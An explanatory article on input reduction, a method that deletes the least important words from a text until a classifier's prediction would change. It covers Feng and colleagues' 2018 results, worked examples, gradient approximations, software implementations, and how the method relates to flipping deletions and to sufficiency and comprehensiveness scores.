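# Input reduction: explaining text classifiers by deleting words until the prediction changes

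## What is input reduction and what is it for?

Input reduction is a method for finding how little of a text a machine-learning model needs to keep giving the same answer. A program repeatedly deletes the word that matters least to the model's answer, stopping when the next deletion would change that answer. The remaining words are the reduced input.

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, introduced the method with a question about the inventor Nikola Tesla. Their model received a short passage saying that in 1899 John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 for Tesla to develop a new lighting system, but Tesla spent the money on his experiments in Colorado Springs instead. Asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", the model correctly answered "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1. Input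 reduction then shortened the question to the single word "did" and left the passage unchanged. The model gave the same answer, and its confidence rose to 0.91.

A person who saw the passage with only the word "did" as the question would not know what to answer. Perhaps "did" is all the model used from the original question, in which case the fragment is an accurate explanation that exposes a flaw in the model. Or perhaps the model has no sensible way of handling a question this short, and its answer reveals little about how it handled the full one. Most research on input reduction bears on which of these interpretations is right.

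### Labels, confidence and heatmaps

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text, such as "spam" or "not spam". It calculates a probability for each label and predicts the label with the highest one. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes a software toolkit in which a sentiment classifier takes the sentence "this demo is amazing!" and returns one probability for "positive" and one for "negative". The model's confidence is the probability it gives to the label it predicts. The model calculates this number itself, and predictions made with a confidence of 0.9 are not guaranteed to be right nine times in ten.

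People who want to know why a classifier chose its label often start with a heatmap, a copy of the text with darker shading on the words that mattered more. One common way to compute the shading is to delete a single word, run the model again and record how far confidence in the original label falls, which is called the word's leave-one-out importance. The program puts each word back before deleting the next, so a twenty-word review takes twenty extra runs. The other common way, which takes less computation, uses gradients. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and the gradient measures how steeply the output would change if those numbers shifted slightly. One forward and one backward pass through the network give an estimate for every word.

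Heatmaps can be informative. Wallace and colleagues show one for BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on a sentence whose missing subject "rushed to the emergency room to see her patient". BERT's top prediction is "nurse", at 47.1%, with "doctor" at 10.0%. The gradient heatmap highlights "emergency" and "her", so a reader can see that the pronoun influenced the predicted occupation.

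A heatmap scores each word while all the others are still in place. Readers may take the dark words to be the basis for the prediction, but the model hasn't been tested on those words alone. Input reduction removes the pale words and checks what the model predicts from the rest.

### Necessary words and sufficient words

Someone who carries a front-door key and a back-door key can lose either one and still get into the house, so each key is sufficient and neither is necessary. If the house has only one door, with two locks that take different keys, both keys are necessary and neither is sufficient on its own.

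Leave-one-out importance measures whether a word is necessary in its context. If a review describes a film as both "superb" and "wonderful", deleting either word may barely change the classifier's confidence, although either word alone would have produced the label "positive". A heatmap of that review could therefore show both words as unimportant. Input reduction instead produces a sufficient subset, meaning a set of the input's words that yields the same prediction without the others.

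The difference matters in hate-speech detection. *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) uses the example "I hate women". For a perfect classifier, "women" should be fairly necessary, because hate speech needs a target group and "I hate oranges" has none, but it should not be sufficient, because merely mentioning women is not hateful. A classifier that treats "women" as sufficient will flag harmless sentences, and a heatmap with one score per word does not distinguish it from a sound classifier. Balkır and colleagues scored necessity and sufficiency separately on real hate-speech models and found that different values were associated with different kinds of false alarm.

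A word can also push towards a label without being enough for it. *Simplifying the explanation of deep neural networks with sufficient and necessary feature-sets* (2020) examines a network that sorts questions by the type of answer they call for. The network put "how far is it from Denver to Aspen?" in the class for numbers. Several phrases raised the score for that class, "denver" and "from denver" among them, yet only "far is" and "how far is" could carry the decision alone. (The test there switched off the parts of the network that responded to the other phrases, which is not quite the same as deleting words.)

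Across many texts, sufficiency and necessity are matters of degree, and *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) defines them as probabilities. For the word "great" in film reviews, sufficiency would be the share of reviews containing "great" that the model labels positive, and necessity would be the share of positively labelled reviews that contain "great".

"Sufficient" also has a stricter sense, which input reduction does not test. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (Weinbauer, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as sufficient only if every input that contains it gets the same label. By that standard, "great" is not a sufficient explanation of a positive review, because a negative review can contain it too, as in "not great". The paper's weaker standard, deletion sufficiency, requires only that the prediction stay the same when everything outside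 the explanation is deleted from this particular text. A reduced input meets the weaker standard by construction, but the prediction may change when other words surround it.

### Three tasks

Feng and colleagues ran their main experiments on three public datasets, and these recur in much of what follows.

*SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) is a reading comprehension dataset of 107,785 questions on Wikipedia passages. Each answer is a "span", a stretch of text from the passage. For example, the answer to "What causes precipitation to fall?" is the word "gravity" where it appears in the passage.

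SNLI tests inference between two sentences. To build it, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015, *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*) showed crowd workers a photo caption, such as "Two dogs are running through a field". They asked the workers to write one new caption that was definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). The original caption is the premise, and each new caption is a hypothesis.

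Visual question answering (VQA) pairs a picture with a question about it, such as "How many slices of pizza are there?" For *VQA*, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues (2015) gathered about 760,000 such questions on about 250,000 images. Most answers are a single word.

SNLI is plainly a classification task, with three labels. VQA and SQuAD also qualify because the model chooses among fixed candidates and assigns a probability to each. In VQA the candidates are a list of possible answers, and the model that Agrawal and colleagues built outputs a probability for each answer class. In SQuAD the candidates are positions in the passage. The system that Feng and colleagues tested uses one classifier for the word where the answer begins and another for the word where it ends, then picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. Deleting words from the question does not alter the passage,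 so the candidates stay the same throughout. Feng and colleagues counted an answer as unchanged only if the model chose exactly the same span.

They reduced only the question in SQuAD and VQA, and only the hypothesis in SNLI, leaving the other input intact. In the Tesla example, the model therefore still had the full passage along with the word "did". A reduced question does not show how much the prediction depended on the passage.

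Input reduction works equally well on a single text. Feng and colleagues report similar results for sentiment analysis and for Quizbowl, a trivia game. They preferred to demonstrate it on pairs of texts because the absurdity is easier to see. A person could reasonably label a film review from a single remaining word such as "dreadful", but a question reduced to one word is rarely still a question.

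### From word erasure to input reduction

Researchers were already studying networks by deleting parts of their input. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased whole words, units inside the network and single numbers in word representations, and measured the damage each time. On sentences from film reviews, their word scores made sense to a human reader. Losing words like "loved", "entertainment" and "greatest" affected the networks most. Some scores were negative, which means that the model did better without the word. In "flat, but with a revelatory performance by michelle williams", an unfavourable verdict, the word "revelatory" was misleading the network. Li and colleagues also searched for the smallest set of words whose removal would change the model's label.

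Two years later, Feng and colleagues reversed this approach by deleting the words with the lowest leave-one-out importance scores. They reasoned that if these scores identify the words that matter, the words left over should be roughly the ones shaded darkest in a heatmap. Instead, the reduced inputs often came down to one or two words that crowd workers could make little sense of. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the models and treat the fragments as symptoms of overconfidence.

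In October of the same year, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) proposed a closely related procedure with a much more hopeful purpose in *What made you do this?*. Their sufficient input subset, or SIS, is a minimal set of features that keeps the model's confidence above a chosen threshold when neutral stand-ins replace all the others. They present such a subset as a justification of the decision from the model's point of view. They applied the procedure to beer reviews, DNA sequences and images of handwritten digits, and many of the results are easy to read. In reviews that the model judged positive about aroma, for example, one group of subsets consists of words like "grapefruit", "mango" and "pineapple".

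Within one year, two groups had built nearly the same tool, one to explain decisions and the other to show how badly explanation can go wrong. Their results don't directly conflict, because the groups used different tasks, ways of removing words, and stopping rules. A fruit word is also a reasonable basis for judging aroma, while "did" is not a reasonable basis for any prediction.

Researchers have since asked the same question about models that write free text. *Prompt Minimization* (2026) looks for the shortest prompt that preserves a large language model's output, partly to save computation and partly to learn which information the output depends on. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) studies few-shot prompts, which demonstrate a task with a few worked examples. It reports cutting an average of 65.3% of their characters, with a range of 38.4% to 87.3%, without changing the content of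 the output. The paper attributes the spread mainly to model size, though on average it could cut less from prompts for its 24-billion-parameter Mistral model than for the 8-billion-parameter Llama. Because these models do not choose from a fixed list of labels, deciding whether an answer has stayed the same requires a judgement about meaning, so the figures are not directly comparable with those for classifiers.

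### Explaining a prediction and testing a model

As an explanation, a reduced input shows a user which words were enough for one particular prediction. Wallace and colleagues give an example from named entity recognition, where a model tags the names of people, organisations and places in a sentence. They reduced the sentence once for each tag. The word "named" was enough for the person tag, "at" for the organisation tag and "in downtown" for the location tag. The phrase "in downtown" looks like a sensible cue for a place, and it suggests a rule the model may be following, which a developer can check on new sentences. The word "at" is a much weaker cue for an organisation, and a developer might want to know that it was enough for the model.

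The same toolkit classifies input reduction as an adversarial attack, a method that modifies an input to expose a model's weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues do so because the reduced inputs are usually nonsense, yet models still make confident predictions on them. The other use of input reduction is therefore as a stress test. A model that estimates its uncertainty well should become less confident as the words that make a question answerable are removed, and input reduction tests this starting from ordinary inputs rather than random noise. Feng and colleagues recommend it for testing both a model's uncertainty estimates and the explanations people draw from them.

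Developers can also use a stress test to measure whether a repair worked. Feng and colleagues trained their SQuAD model further, rewarding uncertain predictions on reduced questions while continuing to train it on normal ones. When they reduced the Tesla question again, the deletions stopped at "spend Astor money on ?", with the same answer as before and a confidence of 0.52.

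## How does the procedure work, step by step?

Input reduction needs a score for each word and a rule for stopping. The score is the word's leave-one-out importance, which Feng and colleagues write as a difference between two confidences:

g(xᵢ | x) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

Here x is the text, xᵢ is one of its words, and y is the label the model predicts for the full text. f(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y when its input is x. If this probability is 0.80 with a word and 0.65 without it, the word's importance is 0.15. A word's importance is 0 if deleting it leaves the probability unchanged, and negative if deleting it raises the probability.

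### The loop

1. Run the model on the full text and record the label it predicts, y.
2. Compute the importance of every word still in the text.
3. Delete the word with the lowest importance.
4. Run the model on the shortened text. If it still predicts y, return to step 2 with the shortened text as x.
5. If it predicts something else, put the last deleted word back and stop. The words now in the text are the reduced input.

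The label y is the model's own prediction, and it stays fixed throughout. Feng and colleagues never gave the procedure the correct label, so a user can reduce a text that the model got wrong and see which words are enough to produce the mistake.

Step 2 repeats after every deletion because the scores can change sharply. One SQuAD question in the same paper is "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" In the second round, "advertisement" was the most important word. After one more deletion it was the least important, so the program removed it.

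The stopping rule depends only on the predicted label, so confidence can fall a long way before the loop ends. For another SQuAD question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the model correctly answered "Stanford University". Its confidence in the first and last words of that answer started at 0.90 and 0.89, and both stayed at 0.88 or above through five deletions. The sixth deletion removed "Where" and cut them to 0.40 and 0.50, but the answer didn't change, so the procedure accepted "did practice Super ?". In a task with two labels, the predicted label always has a probability of at least 0.5, but with three labels 0.34 can be enough. A user who wants a confident fragment has to add a threshold, as Carter and colleagues did.

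### A worked example

A simple sentiment model makes the steps easy to check by hand. It gives each word a fixed weight, adds up the weights of the words present and adds a bias of −0.5. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−s), turns the total s into a probability, which is the model's confidence in "positive". The model predicts "positive" if this is above 0.5 and "negative" if it is below.

The text is "The plot drags but the acting is superb". The weights are −0.2 for "plot", −1.5 for "drags", 0.2 for "but", 0.1 for "acting", 2.5 for "superb" and 0 for the other words. They add up to 1.1, and the bias of −0.5 lowers the total to 0.6. The logistic function turns 0.6 into a confidence of 0.646, so the model predicts "positive".

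| Step | Text before the deletion | Word deleted | Its importance | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The plot drags but the acting is superb | drags | −0.245 | 0.891 |
| 2 | The plot but the acting is superb | plot | −0.018 | 0.909 |
| 3–5 | The but the acting is superb | The, the, is | 0 each | 0.909 |
| 6 | but acting superb | acting | 0.009 | 0.900 |
| 7 | but superb | but | 0.019 | 0.881 |
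| 8 | superb | superb | 0.503 | 0.378 |

The eighth deletion leaves an empty text with a confidence of 0.378, so the prediction changes to "negative". The program puts "superb" back and returns it as the reduced input, with a confidence of 0.881.

The procedure first removed the words that counted against "positive", which raised the model's confidence from 0.646 to 0.909. Confidence can rise this way even when nothing is wrong with the model, as here, but the rise does mean that the output leaves out evidence against the prediction. Someone who sees only "superb" at 0.881 would not learn that the review was mixed, or that "drags" had lowered the model's confidence most of the way to 0.5.

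The bias also matters. If it were +0.5 instead of −0.5, the model would give an empty text a confidence of 0.622 in "positive". The procedure would still delete the words in the same order and leave "superb" until last, but the label would no longer depend on it. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (Haraguchi, Shirai and colleagues, 2023) applies a version of input reduction to RoBERTa, a successor to BERT. If the prediction never changes, the program outputs the last remaining token, which the paper cautions may not be a genuine pattern in the model. Running the model once on an empty text, if it accepts one, would show whether this could happen.

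### Estimating importance with gradients

Step 2 takes most of the computation. For a 20-word text, the program runs the model 20 times to choose the first deletion, 19 times to choose the second, and so on. Including the initial run on the full text, getting down to one word takes 1 + (20 + 19 + … + 2) = 210 runs. Step 4 adds no runs, because the run that scored a deletion also shows whether the label changes. For a text of n words, the total is n(n + 1)/2, so a 200-word review could take 20,100 runs.

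Feng and colleagues avoided most of this by estimating importance from gradients. The estimate is the dot product of the word's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it in the network) and the matching gradient, which holds one slope for each of those numbers:

g(xᵢ | x) ≈ (embedding of xᵢ) · (gradient of f(y | x) with respect to that embedding)

The program computes the dot product by multiplying each number in the word's embedding by the matching slope and adding up the results. This estimates the effect of removing the word, which is roughly like setting its whole embedding to zero. If the slopes stayed constant as the embedding shrank to zero, the dot product would exactly equal the confidence lost.

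A single forward-backward pass covers every word, so the 20-word text needs one pass at each length from 20 words down to 1, for a total of 20 passes instead of 210. The 200-word review needs 200 instead of 20,100. The backward half of each pass also takes time, so the speedup is smaller than the ratio of these counts, but it grows with the length of the text.

In the simple sentiment model, whose word weights can be treated as embeddings one number long, the estimate is less accurate for heavily weighted words. In the full text, the estimated importance of "but" is 0.046 and the true importance is 0.047. For "drags" the estimate is −0.343 and the true value is −0.245, and for "superb" they are 0.572 and 0.516. Deleting a heavily weighted word moves the total to a part of the logistic curve with a different slope, so the straight-line estimate overshoots. The estimates still rank the words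 correctly, and the program uses only the ranking to choose a deletion.

The ranking can also be wrong in a real network, but Feng and colleagues report that the approximation selected the same words for removal as an exhaustive search. They used the approximation in all their experiments. Their models used recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, and the agreement may not hold for other designs.

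A poor estimate can lead the program to delete the wrong word early, so that the loop stops sooner and leaves a longer fragment. The output is still valid, because the program checks the label by running the model on the shortened text. Gradients also require access to the model's internals. The exact calculation needs only the probabilities, so it works on a model that someone else hosts if the service returns them.

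### Trying several deletions at once

Always deleting the least important word can leave more words than necessary. Suppose a long review says "not bad" in one place and "superb" in another. Deleting "superb" may lower the model's confidence less than deleting "not", because "bad" without "not" pushes the model strongly toward a negative prediction. The basic loop then deletes "superb" first and may later get stuck at "not bad", where removing either word changes the label. If it had deleted "not" at the start, despite the larger drop in confidence, it might have reached the single word "superb".

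Feng and colleagues wanted the shortest reduced inputs they could find, so they added beam search, a method that follows several promising options in parallel instead of committing to one. At each step their program considers deleting any of the least important words, up to a number called the beam size. With a maximum beam size of k and L words left in the text, the beam size is:

max(1, min(k, L − 3))

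The program uses k = 5, because larger values gave comparable results and five kept the computation reasonable. It considers five possible deletions while at least eight words remain, four at seven words, three at six, two at five, and one at four or fewer. As long as four or more words remain, the three with the highest importance are never candidates for deletion.

The model's prediction must still match the original for every shortened text. The search often ends with several equally short reduced inputs, and Feng and colleagues used all of them when they retrained their models on reduced inputs. Searching this way takes extra computation. If the search keeps five shortened texts and tries five deletions on each, there are up to 25 new texts to check at every step.

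### What the user has to decide

The five steps leave several choices open, and each can change the output.

In a task with two texts, the user can choose one to shorten, and the result covers only that text. Both can also be reduced together, as Haraguchi and colleagues did on an inference task. They treated the premise and hypothesis as a single sequence and could then see which sentence the remaining words came from.

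It also matters whether the procedure deletes whole words or pieces of words. The models in the 2018 experiments had one embedding per word. They treated punctuation and the ending "'s" as separate words, which is why the retrained model's version of the Tesla question reads "spend Astor money on ?". BERT and most later models split less common words into pieces called subword tokens. "Dumplings" might become "dump" and "lings", and a program that deletes tokens could then remove "lings" and leave "dump", a very different word. Deleting whole words avoids this, but it requires a way to combine the scores of the pieces. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) averaged them when ranking words by gradient.

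Ties don't affect the result in the worked example, where the three words with zero weight can be deleted in any order. In a neural network, the order can affect later deletions. If a review contains two equally strong words of praise, the tie-breaking rule may decide which one remains, and a different rule would give the user a different explanation.

Some words may need to be exempt from deletion. In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) applied input reduction to a BERT model that classifies the sentiment towards a particular target in a sentence, such as the dumplings in "I love their dumplings". They never deleted the words that named the target, because without them the model would have had no target to classify. They also point out that the method works only if the model's confidence is meaningful on unseen inputs. They argue that it was meaningful enough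 because most of the reduced inputs in their examples could be interpreted meaningfully. This is a weak check, because a fragment can make sense to a reader even when the model's confidence in it is badly wrong.

Finally, the user decides what counts as the same prediction. With a fixed set of labels, the prediction is the same if the label is the same. Under the exact-span rule that Feng and colleagues used for SQuAD, a change from "Colorado Springs experiments" to "his Colorado Springs experiments" would have ended the reduction, even though a reader would accept either answer. A looser rule would allow more deletions from the question.

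The basic procedure deletes words, while Haraguchi and colleagues masked them. The choice between deleting and masking can affect the result as much as any other choice.

### Software implementations

TextAttack, a Python package for attacking language models, includes a recipe named after the 2018 paper. The recipe follows the same idea but differs from the published procedure in several ways.

| | Feng and colleagues | TextAttack recipe |
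|---|---|---|
| How it scores a word | Gradient estimate | Deletes the word and runs the model |
| When it scores the words | After every deletion | Once, on the full text |
| Deletions considered at each step | Up to five | One |
| Words it never deletes | None | Stop words and the last remaining word |
| Label it preserves | The model's prediction | The correct label |

The most important difference is that the TextAttack recipe does not recalculate importance after each deletion. Its ranking function deletes each word of the initial text in turn, scores the results and returns a fixed order, which the search then follows. This does not affect the result in the worked example, because each word's weight is independent of its neighbours, so the order never changes. In a case like the QuickBooks question, where "advertisement" went from most to least important after one deletion, a list drawn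 up at the start would be out of date almost immediately.

Ranking the words once takes far fewer model runs than rescoring them after every deletion. A 20-word text with no protected words takes about 40 runs: one on the full text, 20 to rank the words and up to 19 to delete them. Yoo and colleagues measured the trade-off on a related problem, replacing words with synonyms until a classifier changes its label. On Yelp reviews, with a BERT model and synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet, a search that reconsidered every word after each change made 1,480 model calls on average and succeeded 63.2% of the time. Ranking the words once by deletion took 238 calls and succeeded 54.3% of the time. On a set of much shorter film reviews, the call counts were closer, at 69 and 40. The success rates apply only to synonym attacks, but the number of runs grows in the same way for input reduction,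 with the square of the text's length when the program rescores and in proportion to the length when it ranks once.

The recipe's scoring formula rewards deleting words first and model confidence second. A text scores 0 if the model no longer predicts the original label. Any other text scores the share of words deleted so far, plus the model's confidence divided by the original number of words. Because confidence is at most 1, it can break a tie between two texts of the same length but cannot outweigh an extra deletion. During ranking, every candidate is one word shorter than the original, so confidence alone decides the order. The word whose removal leaves the model most confident comes first, as in the paper.

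That match holds only for the recipe's default setting. TextAttack's ranking function also has a gradient option, which a user might choose hoping to get Feng and colleagues' approximation with less computation. This option measures the size of the gradient without multiplying by the embedding, so it cannot distinguish words that support the label from words that oppose it. It also ranks the largest values first, so input reduction would begin by deleting the words to which the model is most sensitive.

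Protecting stop words (very common words such as "the" and "is") changes the output. If the protected list includes "the", "but" and "is", the recipe would reduce the worked example to "The but the is superb" instead of "superb". The average length of its reduced inputs is therefore not comparable with the figures from the 2018 experiments. The rule also prevents the kind of result that made the method known, because a question cannot shrink to "did" if the program has to keep all its other common words.

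TextAttack's input reduction recipe compares each prediction with the correct label and skips any text that the model misclassifies, so it cannot explain the model's errors. Errors are often what a developer most wants to understand, and Rietzler and colleagues used input reduction partly to look for the causes of a model's errors. One way to include misclassified texts is to give the program the model's own prediction in place of the correct label.

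The toolkit that Wallace and colleagues built on the AllenNLP library is closer to the original and uses both gradients and beam search. AllenNLP's input reduction class has a default beam size of three instead of five. The user names the part of the input to shorten and can list tokens to keep. For named entity recognition, where one sentence has many predictions, the class checks for a field called "tags" so it can handle each tag separately. The documentation calls this approach brittle because renaming the field could break the code.

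AllenNLP's maintainers have stopped adding features and upgrading the libraries it depends on, and they committed to fixing bugs only until 16 December 2022. Anyone who wants to run its version of input reduction today will probably have to install old releases of those libraries. TextAttack has continued to change, and its later documentation lists a setting for the ranking function, `truncate_words_to`, that the earlier code did not have.

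## How does it differ from deletions that flip the answer?

A flipping deletion is a set of words whose removal from the full text changes the model's prediction. The search for one tries to remove as few words as possible. Like input reduction, it deletes words and reruns the model, and both searches can rank words by leave-one-out importance. Input reduction deletes the least important words first, while the search for a flipping deletion starts with the most important.

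| | Input reduction | Search for a flipping deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Delete as many words as possible | Delete as few words as possible |
| Stopping rule | Stop just before the label changes | Stop as soon as the label changes |
| Words to delete first | Those with the lowest importance | Those with the highest importance |
| Result | The words left in the text | The words taken out |
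| Fault it can expose | Too little sensitivity: the label survives a loss of meaning | Too much sensitivity: the label changes after a trivial edit |

The simplest way to look for a deletion that flips the answer is to delete the most important word first. When words interact, this can miss a smaller deletion that would also flip the answer, so some methods search differently.

### Methods for finding a flipping deletion

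Many advertisers use classifiers to keep their ads off web pages with adult content or hate speech. Martens and Provost (2014), in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, looked for a way to tell customers, managers and developers why such a classifier had blocked a particular page. They define an explanation as a set of words on the page such that deleting every occurrence of them changes the class, but deleting only some of the words does not.

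For one page with the label "adult", the explanation consisted of "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult". The less obvious word, "welcome", fits because some adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm that they are adults. The explanations were often about a dozen words long, while the vocabularies of such classifiers range from tens of thousands to millions of words.

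Martens and Provost explain only why a page got the label of interest, such as "adult", not why it got the default label. A page with no evidence of adult content gets the default label, and usually no deletion would change this. The sentiment model from the worked example behaves the same way. It labels an empty text "negative", so deleting every word is guaranteed to flip a positive review. No deletion can flip a negative review that has no words of praise, so input reduction would shrink it to nothing.

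A deletion is minimal in this definition if no smaller part of it would flip the label, so a minimal deletion is not always the smallest one. Suppose the sentiment model gives a review a total of 2.5, bias included. Deleting one word with a weight of 3 flips the label, and so does deleting three words with a weight of 1 each. Both deletions are minimal, even though the first removes fewer words.

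Li and colleagues looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. Checking every possible set soon becomes impractical, because a 120-word review contains 7,140 pairs of words, 280,840 triples and more than eight million sets of four. They therefore trained a second model to decide whether to keep or remove each word. It learned by trial and error, receiving a reward of 0 if the label stayed the same and 1/|D| if it changed, where |D| is the number of words removed. Changing the label by removing four words thus earned 0.25, compared with 1 for removing a single word. Another term in the reward discouraged switching back and forth between keeping and removing within a sentence, so that the model would tend to remove whole phrases.

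They tested this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, using classifiers that predicted a score from 1 to 5 for one aspect of the hotel, such as its rooms or location. The deleted phrases tended to be about the aspect being scored. The search had to remove more words for a classifier built on a recurrent network than for one built on a memory network (a design that stores parts of the text and looks them up), and with the recurrent network it sometimes removed passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the memory network was the better model. But the evidence is a handful of sample reviews, and the search is approximate, so when it returns a long deletion, it may simply have missed a shorter one.

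Other methods change characters instead of whole words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) uses gradients to estimate which single character substitution would most increase the model's error, and a beam search to find several substitutions that work well together. It treats a deletion as a series of substitutions. To delete the "r" from "great", for example, it would shift each later letter one place left and leave a blank at the end.

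### Attack or explanation?

HotFlip is an attack meant to make a classifier fail. Martens and Provost offer a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have led to a different label. Both can produce a small edit that changes the label, but they differ in whether the label ought to have changed.

Suppose a classifier labels "not worth seeing" as negative and switches to positive when "not" is deleted. The new label is right for the new text, and the deletion identifies a word the original decision depended on. If deleting "the" from a long review also flipped the label, the classifier would be making an error. The search cannot distinguish these cases, so a person has to read the shortened text and judge which label is correct.

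Attacks on image classifiers mostly add noise too faint for a person to notice, so the correct label stays the same. In language, most edits to a sentence change its meaning, as Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They left the question unchanged and added a sentence to the end of the passage that did not contradict the correct answer, so a model that then changed its answer had made a mistake. Deleting a word, however, usually removes information and may change the correct answer. A flip after a deletion is therefore weak evidence of a fault until someone has checked the remaining text.

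### When either of two words is enough

The sentiment model can also illustrate how the two searches are related. In the text "superb acting and a moving story", the weights are 2.5 for "superb", 2.0 for "moving", 0.2 for "acting", 0.1 for "story" and 0 for "and" and "a". With the bias of −0.5, the total is 4.3, which gives a confidence of 0.987 in "positive".

Input reduction deletes "and", "a", "story", "acting" and "moving", leaving "superb" with a confidence of 0.881. The word "moving" alone would also have preserved the prediction, at 0.818. Removing "superb" from the full text lowers the model's confidence only to 0.858, and removing "moving" instead lowers it to 0.909. Changing the label requires deleting both, which leaves "acting and a story" at 0.450. A reader who saw only the reduced input might expect the prediction to change without "superb", but the flipping deletion shows that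 "moving" must be deleted too.

The flipping deletion had to include a word from each minimal sufficient subset, here "superb" and "moving". This holds for any text in which adding words back never destroys sufficiency. If a deletion left some sufficient subset untouched, the remaining text would be that subset plus any other words not deleted. It would therefore still be sufficient, and the label would not change.

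Conversely, a deletion that removes at least one word from every minimal sufficient subset always changes the label. If the remaining text still produced the original label, it would contain a minimal sufficient subset, but the deletion has left none intact.

A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. The minimal flipping deletions are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sufficient subsets, and vice versa. Someone who knew all the minimal sufficient subsets could work out every minimal flipping deletion without running the model again, but input reduction normally returns only one of these subsets.

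The hitting-set relation can fail when a text contains evidence against its label. Suppose the review reads "superb acting and a moving, if tedious, story", with a weight of −2.5 for "tedious" and 0 for "if". The total is 1.8, so the model still predicts "positive", at 0.858. The word "superb" is still sufficient on its own. But deleting "moving" alone flips the label, at 0.450, even though "superb" is still in the text, because "tedious" cancels it out. Negation can do the same, as in "not great". Both are common in real reviews, so the relation is not a safe assumption for a neural classifier under plain deletion.

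Under the stricter kind of sufficiency, which guarantees the result whatever replaces the other parts of the input, a set of changes that can flip the answer always overlaps every sufficient set. Cuartas Granada, Ignatiev and Stuckey (2026) prove this in *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* for simple machines that accept or reject strings of characters. One of their machines rejects "accc". Keeping the first and second characters guarantees rejection, and so does keeping the first and fourth. Getting the string accepted requires allowing changes to either the first character or both the second and the fourth, and each of these options includes at least one character from each pair that guarantees rejection.

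### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

A label either changes or stays the same, so it can hide a large loss of confidence. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, use two scores that record the size of the loss. They apply them to a rationale, which is a part of the text offered as support for a prediction. With r for the rationale, and the other symbols as before:

sufficiency = f(y | x) − f(y | r)

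comprehensiveness = f(y | x) − f(y | x without r)

Sufficiency measures how much confidence the model loses when it is given only the rationale, so a low score is good despite the name. Comprehensiveness measures how much confidence it loses when the rationale is removed, so a high score is good. A negative comprehensiveness score means the model became more confident without the words that supposedly supported its prediction.

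For "superb acting and a moving story", the scores are:

| Rationale | Confidence with only the rationale | Sufficiency | Confidence without the rationale | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 0.881 | 0.11 | 0.858 | 0.13 |
| moving | 0.818 | 0.17 | 0.909 | 0.08 |
| superb, moving | 0.982 | 0.00 | 0.450 | 0.54 |

The reduced input "superb" scores fairly well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness. Input reduction tends to produce this pattern when a text contains redundant evidence for the label, because it deletes all the evidence that isn't needed to keep the prediction. The pair of words scores well on both measures.

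A good sufficiency score does not mean that a rationale makes sense. In the Tesla example, where confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91, treating "did" as the rationale gives a sufficiency of −0.13, which is a better score than the full question would get.

Some explanation methods give every word a score instead of selecting a rationale. For these, DeYoung and colleagues treat the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words as the rationale and average the results. They also score randomly ordered words, because both measures depend on the model as well as on the explanation. LIME is a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text. On film reviews, random orderings had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330, while LIME did much better, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 and a sufficiency of 0.093.

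On a version of SNLI with human-marked rationales, DeYoung and colleagues also ranked words by attention, the weights that a network uses to combine information from different words. Attention did worse than random orderings on sufficiency (0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better) but slightly better on comprehensiveness (0.105 against 0.081, where higher is better). A method can thus find words whose removal matters a little more than average without finding words that can support the label alone.

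### Adversarial inputs that do not change the answer

An adversarial example usually changes a model's answer with an edit that should make no difference. Feng and colleagues call their reduced inputs adversarial even though the answer stays the same. They start from the "rubbish example", a term from image recognition for an input that a model labels with high confidence but a person would not place in any class. An image of pure noise, which looks nothing like the training images, can be a rubbish example. A reduced question, by contrast, starts out valid and may become rubbish after a single deletion.

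This happened with the question about where the Broncos practised for the Super Bowl. In the passage, the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford. Input reduction deleted "Broncos" first, so a reader could no longer tell which team the question was about. The model's answer stayed the same, and its confidence in the first word of that answer rose slightly, to 0.92. Feng and colleagues call such inputs adversarial because they differ so little from valid ones. They add that users could produce such inputs by accidentally leaving out a word.

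The description fits that first deletion better than it fits the final result, because a question cut to "did" has lost nearly all its words and is no longer close to the original in any ordinary sense.

The two faults also need different training. Standard adversarial training adds altered inputs with their original labels, which makes a model less sensitive to small edits. Feng and colleagues instead retrained models on reduced inputs, which makes a model more sensitive to missing words.

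Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, study the second problem without using fragments. A model is undersensitive if it keeps its prediction after a change in meaning that should have altered it. They argue that it is unclear how a model should behave on unnatural text, so they replace words in a question instead of deleting them. The new question usually still reads as a question, but the passage no longer answers it.

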